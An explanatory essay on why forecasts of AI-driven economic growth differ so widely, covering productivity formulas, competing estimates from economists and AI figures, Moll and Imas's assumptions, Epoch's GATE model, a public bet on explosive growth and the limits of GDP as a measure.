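Even so, Benjamin Jones estimates that a tenfold rise in research effort by 2030 would require AI to take over about half of human research tasks. Firms would then have to put the discoveries to use almost immediately. Over a few years, AI that does existing work can raise growth much more than AI that makes discoveries. But this boost lasts only while AI keeps taking over more work. After that, sustained growth would again depend on new ideas and investment.

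### Why forecasts differ so much

For the direct effect of AI on productivity, many economists multiply a few shares together. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the calculation is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The estimated increase in total factor productivity (TFP) is the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of work AI can affect, the share of that work done with AI, and the natural logarithm of the productivity gain in that work. The result is an increase of about 3%. Doubling each of the last three numbers would make the increase eight times as large.

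Economists can reach very different forecasts by putting different numbers into the same formula. Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did this in 2024, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Jones and Tonetti report the results as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for Acemoglu and 0.7 for Aghion and Bunel. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate was 1.5 points of extra growth a year, according to the list of forecasts in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The think tank RAND estimates that AI that can replace people completely would add 3.8 points a year more on average than AI that only assists them, with a median of 2.6, which RAND presents as an upper bound.

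People who work on AI often expect much more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

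Growth rates hide how large these claims are, so Moll and Imas recommend asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years.

| Annual growth | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual rate. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% for the next ten. The table doesn't rule out faster growth, but 30% growth for even 15 years would change life more than the whole industrial era has.

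Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that their disagreement comes more from different beliefs about the world than from different beliefs about AI.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas expect AI to become extremely capable, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

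1. AI takes over work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things that need human contact, messy physical work or scarce materials.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the value it creates.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

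The last assumption may not be necessary, at least for a few years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from new ideas, but it still assumes the other four. The model has no cyberattacks and no fall in demand when people lose their jobs, although unemployment reaches 11.9%. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The model doesn't show whether they would spend or invest enough to keep the economy growing at that pace.

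Jones's essay gives a reason to take the fourth assumption seriously. Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one essential link can damage everything that depends on it. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could add little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system.

Epoch AI reaches a much more optimistic conclusion with GATE, its model of how investment in computing leads to automation and growth. In GATE's default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth passes 30% a year only when AI has automated roughly 50–70% of those tasks. The researchers were surprised by such large effects so far from full automation.

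GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model give fairly similar answers when AI does about 30% of tasks, so the dispute is largely about when AI will reach that share. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of human work and was doing 1.4%. The share it does would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach 30% by the start of 2030. The supply of AI chips has been growing at about that pace, but firms also have to reorganise their work around AI, which has historically been slow.

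Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count as fast growth. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, betting on fast growth is profitable on average if the probability of winning is above 20%.

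Under the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the bet around the start of 2030. Growth of 10% a year would contradict Moll and Imas's forecast but would not be enough for MacAskill's side to win. The bet therefore tests for an extraordinary acceleration, and a win for Moll would not show whether AI had raised growth to 3% or to 12%.

### Is there any sign of it yet?

AI's visible effect on the economy is still small. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America estimated it at 0.1%, compared with world growth of 3.5%, although the bank expects the eventual productivity boom to be ten times as large.

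The formula for TFP predicts a small effect at this stage. With AI doing 1.4% of human work and a log gain of 0.35, the predicted total since 2024 is 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.35, or about 0.3%. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so even a clear jump in the national figures would be hard to attribute to AI. The lack of a jump is also weak evidence about 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios look almost the same until after 2027.

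GDP is also an imperfect measure of AI's contribution, which it can overstate or understate. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it counts the enormous spending on data centres, which adds to output during construction whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. But companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, so the statistics miss part of the new asset. They can also understate the benefits that spread to other firms.

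Some benefits hardly appear in GDP. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a trip or fill in a tax form at home, GDP does not count the time saved. Better health is a larger omission. Conversable Economist notes that discussions of AI focus on jobs and output much more than on possible gains in health. If AI helped researchers find a cheap pill that replaced an expensive operation, patients would live longer, healthier lives, but GDP might barely rise.
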